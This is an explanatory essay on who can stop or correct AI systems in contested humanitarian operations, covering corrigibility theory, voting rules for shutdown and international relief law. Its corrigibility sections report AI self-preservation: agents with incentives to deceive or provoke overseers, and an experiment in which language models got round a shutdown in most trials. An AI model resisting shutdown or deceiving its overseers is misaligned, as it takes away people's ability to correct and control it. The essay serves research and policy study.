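# Who can stop or correct an AI system in a contested humanitarian operation

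## Humanitarian AI and the parties who claim authority over it

Humanitarian AI is the use of artificial intelligence and related automated methods to aid people caught in wars, disasters and displacement. UN agencies, charities and governments use it to forecast hunger, register refugees, choose which households receive food or cash, and answer displaced people's questions. The term covers a wide range of technology. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text) is AI by any definition. Fingerprint databases and formulas that score households for poverty are older and simpler, but they raise many of the same questions about control because their output also helps determine who gets food.

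Humanitarian relief often takes place where several parties claim the right to control it. A government may hold the capital while an armed group holds the countryside. A UN agency runs the programme, a foreign donor pays for it, and a company on another continent owns the AI system it uses. Someone has to be able to stop or change the system when it makes mistakes or when one of these parties dislikes its results, but the parties may disagree about who.

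AI safety researchers call a system *correctable*, or corrigible, when those entitled to stop or change it can do so and the system does not work against them. A *principal* is a party whose instructions the system should follow. *Stopping* a system means ending or pausing what it does, and *redirecting* it means making it do something else, such as ranking households by a different rule. The *fallback* is what happens to people's aid or information once the system is off. Formal models of shutdown mostly concern a machine that might resist a single operator. Today's aid systems, such as fingerprint databases, do not resist shutdown, but people dispute who has the right to order it.

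### What the systems do

Forecasting systems estimate where hunger, floods or displacement will get worse, so that agencies can move supplies early. In April 2026 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) released a new version of its hunger-tracking platform, HungerMap Live, with predictive features that use data on rainfall, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition. According to *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg, 2026), WFP staff used the platform to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres north-west of Mogadishu. They then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. The account comes from the UN's news service and relies on a WFP official, so it is hard to tell whether staff would have found the district without the platform.

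Registration systems record who people are. Since 2015, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has used a biometric system that stores fingerprints and iris scans and checks them against a central database. UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* describes a companion tool that verifies the identity of people collecting food. These tools automate matching and do not forecast or judge need. UNHCR supported the individual registration of 1.9 million refugees and asylum-seekers in 2025, down from 2.7 million in 2024. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) reports that funding shortfalls had cut registration capacity by almost half.

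Targeting means choosing who receives aid when there is not enough for everyone. In 2023 GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, worked with the Government of Bangladesh to run a programme for 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district that hosts many Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf et al., 2025) explains the method. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 households on what they consumed. They used the phone records of those who consented to compute 1,578 statistics, such as how often people called, how varied their contacts were and how they moved between cell towers. They then trained a model to predict consumption from these statistics alone.

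The model identified poor households more accurately than village meetings did, but substantially less accurately than a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from traits a surveyor can check, such as the roof material and the number of rooms. The model's advantage was its lower cost, which matters most when a small budget has to cover screening many people. GiveDirectly describes the model more favorably in its own summary, reporting that phone-based targeting "matched survey-based methods", though it acknowledges later in the summary that the survey test was more accurate.

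Chatbots and AI assistants answer questions about asylum, health care or where to find shelter. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, tested one for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before using it in Signpost, its digital information service. Staff scored the answers for safety and for sensitivity to the person asking, and the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person review every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model, according to its research chief, Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*.

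Remotely operated vehicles are further off. WFP drivers take aid through Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda in Sherps, amphibious trucks with giant wheels. After several drivers died, WFP asked the German Aerospace Centre to fit the trucks with AI and remote controls, so that an operator in a safe place can steer the last and most dangerous stretch. The project's coordinator told AFP that he expects field trials in Uganda in 2028 (*Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, Geo News, 2026). He said full autonomy would be possible, but that no algorithm could safely handle a truck suddenly surrounded by hungry people.

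Much of the interest in humanitarian AI comes from falling budgets. According to Annan, aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024, and *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* describes AI as "the technology of humanitarian austerity". Yet purpose-built systems are still a small part of aid workers' AI use. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports the best recent figures, from a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Three quarters of respondents used AI tools daily or weekly, mostly commercial products such as ChatGPT, and mostly for writing, research and translation. Fewer than 10% used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite images. About 30% used AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf.

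Organisations have been slower to adopt AI than their staff. Only 9% of respondents said that AI was widely integrated where they worked. Just 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, while 16% reported one in preparation and 45% reported none. Among respondents at UN agencies, 39% reported a formal policy, compared with 31% at international NGOs and 13% at local organisations, whose staff were the heaviest daily users of AI. The sector's shared rules are newer still. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) gives May 2026 as the release date for the first part of the SAFE AI framework, which the UK government funds.

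These percentages cover only people who chose to answer the survey. Over 80% of them were in the Global South, and several may share an employer. *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a May 2026 training guide from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, presents the policy figure as a share of organisations, which the survey did not measure.

### Six claimants

The Bangladesh cash programme involved nearly every kind of party that claims a say over an aid system.

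The *host government* is the recognised government of the country where the operation takes place. Its claim is legal, because the work happens on its territory and international law gives its consent a central place. In Cox's Bazar the government took part through its digital programme, Aspire to Innovate. Elsewhere a *de facto authority*, a group that controls territory without being recognised as its government, may fill the same role. Its legal claim is weaker, but agencies can rarely work in its territory without its agreement.

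The *deploying agency* is the UN body, NGO or ministry that runs the system, in this case GiveDirectly. It claims authority because its staff act on the output and have to answer for the mistakes.

*Donors* claim authority through money. USAID, then the US government's aid agency, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the pilot. Donors can also influence the choice of software. UNHCR notes that several major donors require their partners to use a particular UNHCR system for tracking assistance, even when the donor's money does not pass through UNHCR.

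The *supplier* provides the model, the cloud service or the device platform, and bases its claim to authority on ownership. Google.org is also a supplier, since it helped the International Rescue Committee design its platform for building AI agents, as did Zendesk and Cisco. In Bangladesh, the country's four mobile operators supplied the essential data. They took part free of charge, and the records took longer to arrive than GiveDirectly had expected. A company that helps voluntarily can also withdraw its help if no contract requires it to continue.

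A *regulator* claims authority under statute. The researchers needed permission from the Bangladesh Telecom Regulatory Commission to use the phone records. GiveDirectly describes the approval as a one-time authorisation and wants a permanent procedure before it expands the method.

The last group is the *affected people*, those whose aid, protection or information the system influences, whether or not they use it. They claim authority because they bear the harm when it fails. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, hold that communities have a legitimate claim to explanation, audit and accountability when automated systems make decisions about their aid. The Bangladesh researchers asked households for consent before obtaining their phone records, but some of the people the method affects most were never in the data. GiveDirectly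 acknowledges that phone ownership is lowest among women, people with disabilities and the very poorest, and people without phones have no records that they could refuse to share.

The other five parties can usually back their claims with something they control, such as a permit, a grant or a server, but affected people seldom can. Vinck and Pham point out that consent means little when people must register to get help, and that agencies, donors and vendors often keep control of infrastructure, procurement and funding. How affected people would exercise a power to stop the system is less clear, because they are not a single party and a ranking that excludes one family from aid may be why another receives food.

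### The humanitarian principles

An agency cannot settle these claims by obeying whoever has the most power, because it has committed itself to four principles. *Humanity* means that aid exists to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. *Impartiality* means that agencies give help according to need alone, regardless of nationality, ethnicity, religion or politics. *Neutrality* means that aid workers take no side in a conflict. *Independence* means that they keep their decisions separate from the political, economic and military aims of others, including their funders.

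In a hypothetical divided country, the recognised government holds the south and an armed movement holds the north. A UN agency works in both areas but has food for only half the people who need it, so it uses a model to rank households by need and feeds the neediest first. The government tells the agency to lower the scores of northern villages. If the agency obeys, it breaches impartiality, because it no longer allocates food by need, and neutrality, because it helps the government's war effort by leaving people in the north hungry. Obeying an order from the armed movement to favour its fighters' families would breach both principles to the movement's advantage. A donor that wanted the north left out for foreign-policy reasons would put the agency's independence at risk as well.

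But if the same government points out that the model counts a herding family's animals as wealth when the animals are dying of thirst, the agency should make that correction for herders on both sides of the line. Since the source of an instruction is a poor guide to whether the agency should follow it, the agency has to look at how the change would affect the distribution of food. It may have to do so while the party that gave the order threatens to expel it.

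### The layers of an off switch

Here, "off switch" means any way of ending a system's effect, not only halting the machine. In the divided country, there are at least five places to do this.

| Layer | Who might switch it off, and how | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that hosts the software suspends the agency's account | Deliveries, from the last list the agency saved |
| Output | The agency tells its staff to disregard the ranking | The software, while food moves by some other rule |
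| Data | The government's telecoms regulator blocks access to phone records | New rankings, from older and older information |
| Money | The donor freezes its grant | The ranking, with little food behind it |
| Physical access | The armed movement closes the road north | The whole programme in the south |

Problems are easier for the parties to see at some layers than at others. Everyone notices a closed road within a day. When data stops flowing, however, the model may keep producing lists that look sound but grow less accurate every month, without anyone noticing.

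The agency can withdraw one bad ranking and keep the trucks moving, whereas the donor and the armed movement can only respond to the same ranking by stopping the aid altogether. Most proposals for human oversight concern the AI's outputs. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, for example, defines a "human in the loop" as a person who guides, checks or overrides what the AI produces before anyone acts on it. Vinck and Pham argue that such review protects people only if the reviewer has the authority to intervene, understands the system's limits and can see records of its inputs and outputs, and if those affected can appeal. Even a reviewer who meets these conditions cannot stop the donor from withdrawing the grant or the armed movement from closing the road.

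### What happens after the switch

Turning off an AI system in a relief operation can hurt people, because they still need food while the parties argue. In many industries, turning a machine off is the safe response to doubts about it, since a halted factory robot, for example, hurts no one.

Somalia shows how a lack of funding can stop aid even when the forecasting software still works. WFP has ended emergency food assistance in 30 districts, cut the number of health centres it supports from more than 600 in 2025 to 120, and stopped giving nutritional support to pregnant and breastfeeding women. The software helps WFP choose among places in need, but the agency reaches one in ten of the people who need help. Simon Renk, a WFP official, told Steinberg that better evidence for those choices "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

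A stop can also favour one side. If the agency in the divided country suspends its ranking tool in the north alone, pending a review, and deliveries wait for the result, only northern families go hungry. The agency may have good technical reasons, but the effect on the war is the same as if it had obeyed the government. Leaving a faulty ranking in place also harms people. Whoever can stop the system is choosing between its errors and those of the fallback, and needs to know something about both.

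Vinck and Pham argue that agencies should in most cases not use AI where they cannot provide effective safeguards. That rule is easiest to follow before deployment, because the method the AI replaces may later disappear. UNHCR's food-distribution tool, for example, replaces checks against paper lists, and an operation that has used fingerprints for years may have no up-to-date paper list to return to. Signpost could stop using its AI assistant more easily, because its human moderators could keep answering questions for as long as the IRC can pay them. The moderators, many of them displaced themselves, have guided nearly 591,000 people one to one.

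## The off-switch problem when several parties can press the switch

Research on correctable AI began with one machine and the programmers who built it, a simpler case than a relief operation. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for calling a system corrigible. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' power to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

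These conditions are hard to meet for an agent, a system that chooses its actions to score as high as possible on a measure of success. An agent can usually score higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

Soares and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would remove this incentive. The rule had to make the agent shut down once someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. It also had to make any successors the agent built obey the button, and otherwise leave the agent to do its normal work. Simple rules fail because the reward for shutting down is hard to set. If an agent expects 10 points from its work and 3 from shutting down, it gains by deceiving the programmers into leaving the button alone. If shutting down earns 20 points, it gains by provoking them into pressing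 the button, perhaps by doing damage on purpose.

Making the two rewards equal removes both incentives in the simplest case. But an agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no particular reason to keep the button working, as Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* (2023). They found that no algorithm developed by then satisfied all the conditions that Soares and colleagues had set.

### The off-switch game

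*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes another approach, making the machine unsure of what people want. In the game, a machine is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a human overseer. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and letting the overseer either allow it or switch the machine off.

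An overseer who judges well allows the action when its value, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value of the action after replacing every loss with zero. A machine that does not defer can get at most max(E[U], 0), the larger of the action's average value and zero. Deferring is never worth less than this, and it is worth more whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

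Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to the overseer is worth 6 on average, because the overseer blocks every loss. A machine designed to serve the overseer's interests will therefore not disable the off switch.

The argument depends on the machine being uncertain and the overseer being competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can reliably determine what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. In general, the more certain the machine is and the more often the overseer errs, the less the machine gains by deferring, until ignoring the overseer becomes the better choice.

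Even a competent overseer may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* gives the example of an assistant with file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, while the human knows which version the computer is running, and a mismatch can crash the computer. In games like this, the best joint plan can require the assistant to sometimes act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational. An aid agency and a host government may face a similar problem if the agency holds the survey data and the government knows which roads are open.

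Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more damaging objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values by watching what the person does. The argument for deferring assumes that the machine has a correct picture of what the person might value. In Carey's example, the machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it read a possible loss of 50 as a gain. A machine with this error expects the action to do good whatever the person wants, so nothing the person says can reveal the mistake, and the machine ignores an order to shut down.

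In Carey's game this disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's average score by 2.5 points. No round can add more than 2 points, so the human loses on average under any strategy. Wiring the machine to obey shutdown orders whatever it believes raises the expected score to 0.9. But a faulty machine skips the stage of the game where the order applies if it can, and the human then loses on average again. Carey argues for studying systems whose shutdown depends on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on the whole model being right.

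People who run a simple scoring formula can make the same mistake. In the divided country of the previous section, the model counted a herding family's dying animals as wealth. When the family complains, staff who trust the model have a reason to dismiss the complaint, because its score classes the family as rich.

### When a stop is safe

Carey and Everitt define *shutdown instructability* as a combination of three properties. The system is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever the human asks. It *ensures vigilance* if the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, which rules out deceiving the human or withholding information to avoid a stop. It is *cautious* if stopping it would, on average, leave the human no worse off than some neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties is safe in the sense that its expected value to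 the human does not fall below the baseline.

Carey and Everitt added caution because a system could obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A sensible overseer would hesitate to order a stop that did great harm. They mention an AI in charge of an electricity network, where switching it off directly may be dangerous, and write that a system should ideally hand control back responsibly when it shuts down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) (2020)* uses food distribution as its example of a function in which AI could become so embedded that shutting it down would not be politically viable.

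By this standard, an aid-ranking system with no fallback fails the test of caution, even if its software halts promptly. Vigilance is also a problem. Carey and Everitt note that a system is shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular human. Agency staff who can see a ranking's inputs may know when to stop it, while villagers may learn of an error only when the food truck does not come.

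In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the duty to shut down conditional: a system should shut down on request in certain circumstances, should not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad is mainly concerned with AI that could destroy humanity, and argues that resistance to shutdown in trivial tasks is weak evidence of how a system would behave in a catastrophe.

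In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut the figure to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. Unclear instructions seem to account for much of the behaviour, but a relief agency that uses such models as agents would still need to test them.

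Thorstad also warns that a duty to shut down can be too broad. Researchers have trained agents to be neutral about how long they keep running, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown. In simple grid worlds where agents collect coins, a neutral agent can miss coins it could have reached by staying active longer. In a relief operation, people would miss meals if a system stopped whenever anyone objected.

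The parties to a relief operation would probably fill in C differently. A government might include threats to national security, a donor might include misuse of its money, and families might include being wrongly removed from the list. Some flood programmes avoid part of this disagreement by setting their stop rules in advance.

### Four parties and one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of adding a second human for future work. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation (2019)* leaves open the policy question of which parties may press a stop button and when. It suggests that emergency services may need to press the button without first consulting the owners.

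In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI models to put their designated principal's control above every other aim. In one of their examples, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry. The agent fails the test if it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, because it is pursuing an aim of its own. The example makes sense for a household assistant that must not second-guess its owner, but an aid agency would want to know who had given the order. Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals to later research.

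*Trustworthy Agentic AI (2026)*, a review of AI agents, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It describes designing agents that accept legitimate correction and still resist misuse as an unsolved problem. According to the review, engineering alone cannot settle conflicts between principals, because someone must choose whose interests come first. AI companies have made that choice for their own chatbots by ranking the chatbots' principals, but a company's ranking does not bind a ministry or an armed movement.

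*MPAC (2026)*, a proposed protocol for AI agents that answer to different owners, describes the three options left when no party has authority over the others. The parties can reach agreement, follow an arbitration policy they accepted earlier, or take the dispute to an arbiter they all recognise.

A voting rule is one such policy, and a made-up example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an agency plans to distribute a month's food according to a new ranking. With probability 0.6 the ranking is sound and the distribution is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it is badly wrong and the distribution is worth −10. Stopping is worth −4, because aid lapses while the agency sorts out the problem. Four parties can vote to stop. Each judges the ranking wrongly 20% of the time, and their errors are independent.

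| Who can stop the distribution | Chance that a sound distribution goes ahead | Chance that a harmful one stops | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| One overseer | 80% | 80% | 2.24 |
| Any one of the four parties | 41% | 99.8% | −0.56 |
| Any two together | 82% | 97% | 2.82 |
| Any three together | 97% | 82% | 3.74 |
| All four together | 99.8% | 41% | 2.97 |
| One perfect overseer | 100% | 100% | 4.40 |

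If p is the chance of stopping a sound distribution and q the chance of stopping a harmful one, the expected value is 2 − 8.4p + 2.4q. A mistaken stop loses 14 points, 10 from the undelivered food and 4 from the lapse in aid. A correct stop gains only 6, because people still go without aid. When any one of the four parties can stop the distribution, a sound one survives only if all four judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. The rule stops nearly every harmful distribution, but it also stops so many sound ones that having no switch would be better.

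The results depend heavily on the loss from stopping. If a good fallback reduced it to zero, letting any one party stop the system would be worth 2.45, slightly more than having no switch, but requiring three votes would still be the best shared rule, at 5.11. The results also depend on the harm from a bad ranking. If that harm were 50 instead of 10, and the loss from stopping were again 4, the best rule would require two votes. Letting any one party stop the system would become the best of the four shared rules only if the harm exceeded 340, or 34 times the benefit of a sound distribution.

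In many operations, any one party can already stop the distribution, because the donor, the regulator and the armed movement can each cut off something the programme needs, although nobody chose this as a rule. A voting rule helps only if the parties that can act alone agree to wait for the vote, and it helps the affected people only if they have a vote too.

The example also assumes that the parties' errors are independent. If all four rely on the same field report, and it is wrong 20% of the time, they will all be wrong together. Every shared rule is then worth 2.24, the same as a single overseer. Parties in a conflict often have few independent sources, since fighting or travel restrictions may leave one assessment team as the only witness.

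The assumption of honesty is weaker still. Suppose that one of the four always votes to stop, whatever it believes about the ranking. If any one party can stop the distribution, the programme never runs and the value is −4. Requiring two votes gives 0.28, because the saboteur succeeds if just one honest party votes to stop by mistake. Requiring three gives 3.28, and requiring all four gives 3.16. If the dishonest party instead always votes to continue, perhaps because its own supporters benefit from a faulty ranking, a rule requiring all four votes can never stop the programme, so its value is 2.00, the same as with no switch. Requiring two votes is then best, at 3.28. An agency choosing a rule needs to consider whether a party is more likely to sabotage the programme or to protect a corrupt one.

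The assumption that all parties share the same aims is the hardest to repair. The table values a sound distribution at +10 for everyone, but a government at war with the movement that holds the north may count food reaching northern villages as a loss. Better information would not then change its vote to stop, because the vote would not come from a mistake about the ranking.

### Stopping and redirecting

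So far the parties have only had to decide whether to stop the system or let it continue. If they can also redirect it, they have many more options, and it is harder to ensure that they vote honestly.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different wishes and has to learn those wishes by watching what the people do. Because everyone knows the robot will act on what it learns, each person may behave misleadingly. The paper looks for procedures that give each person a best course of action regardless of what the others do.

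They drew on a theorem about voting by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. When people care mainly about what the robot will do later, and little about the demonstrations themselves, a procedure that doesn't use chance meets the requirement only if there are just two possible outcomes or one person decides for everyone. In a simulation with two people on a small grid, one person did better by being honest when the other's wishes overlapped with theirs, and by misleading the robot when the two wanted different things.

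A simple vote to stop or continue has two outcomes, so a party that wants the distribution to continue cannot do better than vote for that. But the same ranking could be redirected in many ways, such as counting livestock differently, giving more weight to large families or favouring a particular district. A government that wanted a modest shift of food to the south might demand an extreme one, expecting the agency to compromise.

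This is one reason to let many parties stop a system but only a few redirect it. Another is that orders to stop never contradict each other, whereas the government and the armed movement can give orders about northern villages that no ranking could satisfy. A party also has less to gain directly from stopping the system, because a stop cannot send food to its own supporters. The deploying agency alone could then change the ranking, and would be answerable for doing so according to need, while several other parties could still stop the system.

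The main objection is that a party can use a stop as a weapon. Gibbard's theorem concerns whether people gain by misrepresenting their wishes, so it does not cover a party that votes sincerely to stop because it wishes to starve its enemy. A party can also threaten a stop to gain the power it was not supposed to have. If the armed movement can halt deliveries at will, it can offer to let them continue if the agency raises the scores of fighters' families. An agency with no fallback will find that offer hard to refuse.

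A decision about whether to stop the system can also involve more than two possible outcomes. Once the ranking is off, the agency might return to last month's list, give everyone an equal but smaller ration, or send nothing. If the parties can argue over which of these will follow, they are again choosing among several outcomes and have the same incentives to bargain and mislead. The agency can limit the choice to two outcomes by setting the fallback before anyone votes, but whoever sets it gains influence over the result.

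A follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) offers a partial way around the theorem. If people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work, that work shows their preferences, because misrepresenting them would lose them too much reward. Applied to relief, this suggests making a party bear some of the burden of its own decision. A government that had to feed the north during any stop it ordered would have less to gain from ordering one in bad faith, but few agencies could force a government to accept that obligation.

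### A right to override

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes rules for stopping automated systems that run a city's electricity, buildings and traffic lights. Under its rules, a duty engineer may pause a system for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours when measured harm crosses a threshold the city has already adopted. A civic board with community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days for serious or persistent harm, and must give public notice and require a plan to correct the problem. Any resident may request an override, but only the controller or the board can grant one longer than four hours.

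The parties may only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have tested in advance and that meets set standards for safety and access. They may not simply turn it off or invent a replacement. For traffic lights, the fallback is a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. This rule removes much of the parties' freedom to redirect the system and provides the caution that Carey and Everitt require, as long as the fallback works as well in a crisis as it did in the test.

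Mushkani tested the rules in simulations with synthetic data. In a power shortage, the original controller cut off customers with medical or accessibility needs at 5.61 times the rate of everyone else, relative to their demand. After the override the ratio was 0.69, so the protected group lost proportionately less than the others. The total shortfall stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours because the override only moved cuts to other customers, whose losses rose from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours. A similar override of a food ranking would help some families by giving others less, and those others would have reason to contest it.

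The trade-off was milder in the traffic simulation, where the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds. Mushkani says real deployments would need calibration and safeguards against "strategic overrides", meaning overrides used for some purpose other than preventing harm.

A relief agency could adopt the time limits and the tested fallback more easily than it could adopt the civic board. A city has a government that can appoint the board and enforce its decisions, but the two sides in a divided country may not accept any common body. The time limits would need to fit the delivery schedule. A four-hour pause in a monthly food distribution might delay a few trucks, but a 30-day hold could make every family on the list miss a full ration unless the agency had already secured the food, money and road access for its fallback.

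## What the law says about who may stop a relief operation

When the sides in a war accept no common board or arbiter, international law is the closest thing they have to a shared rule on who may stop a relief operation. The main legal texts on relief do not mention software, and diplomats wrote most of them with food convoys and field hospitals in mind. The rules depend on whether a foreign army occupies the territory, two states are at war, a government is fighting rebels, or a disaster has struck in peacetime.

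### The consent of the affected country

The UN's relief system is based on General Assembly resolution 46/182, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, adopted without a vote in December 1991. Under its guiding principles, agencies "should" provide aid with the consent of the affected country, which has the primary role in starting, organising, coordinating and carrying out aid on its territory.

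The same list uses "must" both for humanity, neutrality and impartiality and for respecting the sovereignty of states, so an agency and a government can each find support in it. The resolution also directs the UN's emergency relief coordinator to negotiate access by obtaining the consent of "all parties concerned", a phrase broad enough to include armed groups. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so in wartime the binding rules come from treaties.

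### Occupation, war between states and civil war

A state has the least freedom to refuse aid in territory that its army occupies. Article 59 of the *Geneva Convention (IV) Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949) requires an occupying power to agree to relief schemes and help them succeed when people there lack supplies. In *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), the International Court of Justice applied this duty to Israel in Gaza, including for relief from UN bodies. The duty is binding under the treaty even though the Court's opinion is advisory.

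For wars between states, Article 70 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, provides that relief operations "shall be undertaken" when civilians lack essential supplies, but "subject to the agreement" of the parties concerned. The fullest guide to these rules is the *Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations* (2016), which the lawyers Dapo Akande and Emanuela-Chiara Gillard wrote for OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. It restates the law but is not itself binding. On their reading, the consent of the state where the aid will arrive matters most, and an enemy state's consent is needed only if the aid must cross territory it controls.

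Lawyers disagree most about civil war. Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions allows an impartial organisation to offer its services to the parties to the conflict, but does not specify whose acceptance is enough. Some lawyers conclude that an armed group can accept aid for its own territory if trucks can get there from a neighbouring country without crossing government lines. Akande and Gillard disagree, because Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, requires the state's consent. They conclude that the government's consent is always necessary, but that the government has fewer grounds for refusing aid to people in areas it does not control.

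This reading gives a de facto authority more duties than rights. Like the government, it must let approved aid through quickly. If it controls territory where the state is not meeting civilians' needs, it becomes responsible for meeting them. An offer of aid does not change the authority's legal status. But aid workers need its agreement to travel safely, whether or not the law requires its consent. This gave the Houthi movement in Yemen leverage in its dispute with WFP over fingerprints.

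The UN Security Council can remove the need for a government's consent. In July 2014 it authorised UN agencies and their partners to take aid into Syria through named border crossings, needing only to notify the government. According to Akande and Gillard, the Council had never before dispensed with consent. The arrangement needed regular renewal, and it lapsed in July 2023 after Russia vetoed an extension. Any of the Council's five permanent members could have ended it the same way.

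### When a refusal is arbitrary

Under the treaties, relief "shall" take place but only with consent, and these requirements seem to conflict. Akande and Gillard reconcile them by reading the treaties to mean that a state may refuse, but not arbitrarily. The negotiating record supports this reading, since delegates in the 1970s understood that a state needed "valid reasons" for refusing, not "arbitrary or capricious ones".

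This limit applies only if civilians lack essential supplies, the party responsible for them is not providing enough, and an organisation able to work impartially has offered to help. A refusal is then arbitrary if it breaches the state's other legal duties to those civilians. A government may not keep food out in order to starve people, or block medicine because doctors might treat wounded enemy fighters. It also may not punish a population for an armed group's actions by refusing aid, or systematically reject aid for areas that are home to an ethnic group seen as favouring the enemy.

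On that last point, the guidance covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, which matters for automated systems. A government might require a ranking to include only households with national identity cards. The condition sounds neutral, but it could still be unlawful if one ethnic group has never been able to obtain the cards.

A state with a valid reason to restrict aid still acts arbitrarily if the restriction goes further than its purpose requires in duration, location or type of aid. Fighting on one road may justify closing that road for a week, but not shutting down a province for a season. In Akande and Gillard's view, a government that refuses aid without giving reasons is presumed to be acting arbitrarily, though it can rebut that presumption by explaining itself.

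These tests are harder to apply at a checkpoint than their wording suggests. Neither the treaties nor the guidance names anyone who can rule on a refusal while the food is held up. Some of the experts consulted for the guidance may not agree with all its conclusions.

### Disasters outside war

No general treaty yet governs relief after floods, earthquakes and other disasters. The nearest equivalent is the *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under the draft, the affected state has a duty to protect the people on its territory and the primary role in the "direction, control, coordination and supervision" of relief. The draft also says the state must seek outside help if a disaster clearly exceeds the state's capacity. Outside aid requires the state's consent, which the state may not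 withhold arbitrarily.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state may refuse help if it can and will respond adequately by itself, if it has accepted enough help from others, or if the offer does not respect the humanitarian principles. If an offer meets the rules and there is no other source of help, the Commission strongly infers that a refusal is arbitrary. Failing to answer within a reasonable time can count as a refusal.

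Under the draft articles, any party to the relief, whether the affected state, a donor state, the UN or a charity, may end its part at any time. It must give appropriate notice and consult the others about how to stop. According to the commentary, the decision should take account of whether people still need the help. This is the closest the draft comes to requiring a fallback, and it is weaker than Mushkani's rules for city systems, which require a tested replacement. If a disaster strikes during a war, the law of war prevails and the draft articles only fill the gaps.

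States are now turning the draft into a treaty. Governments submitted amendments, and a working group met in April 2026 to combine them with the draft. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *United Nations Conference of Plenipotentiaries on Protection of Persons*, negotiators will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, and for two more weeks in August if necessary. NGOs with consultative status at the UN may attend as observers and address the meetings.

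The ban on arbitrary refusal may be dropped in the talks. In its *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons*, China proposes deleting the ban. It also wants to exclude armed conflict from the definition of a disaster and to make seeking help optional rather than a duty. China argues that "arbitrarily" is too vague and that other states could use it as a pretext for interference. It cites Algeria, which also wanted the word removed, and Brazil, Iran and the United Kingdom, which questioned how anyone would apply it.

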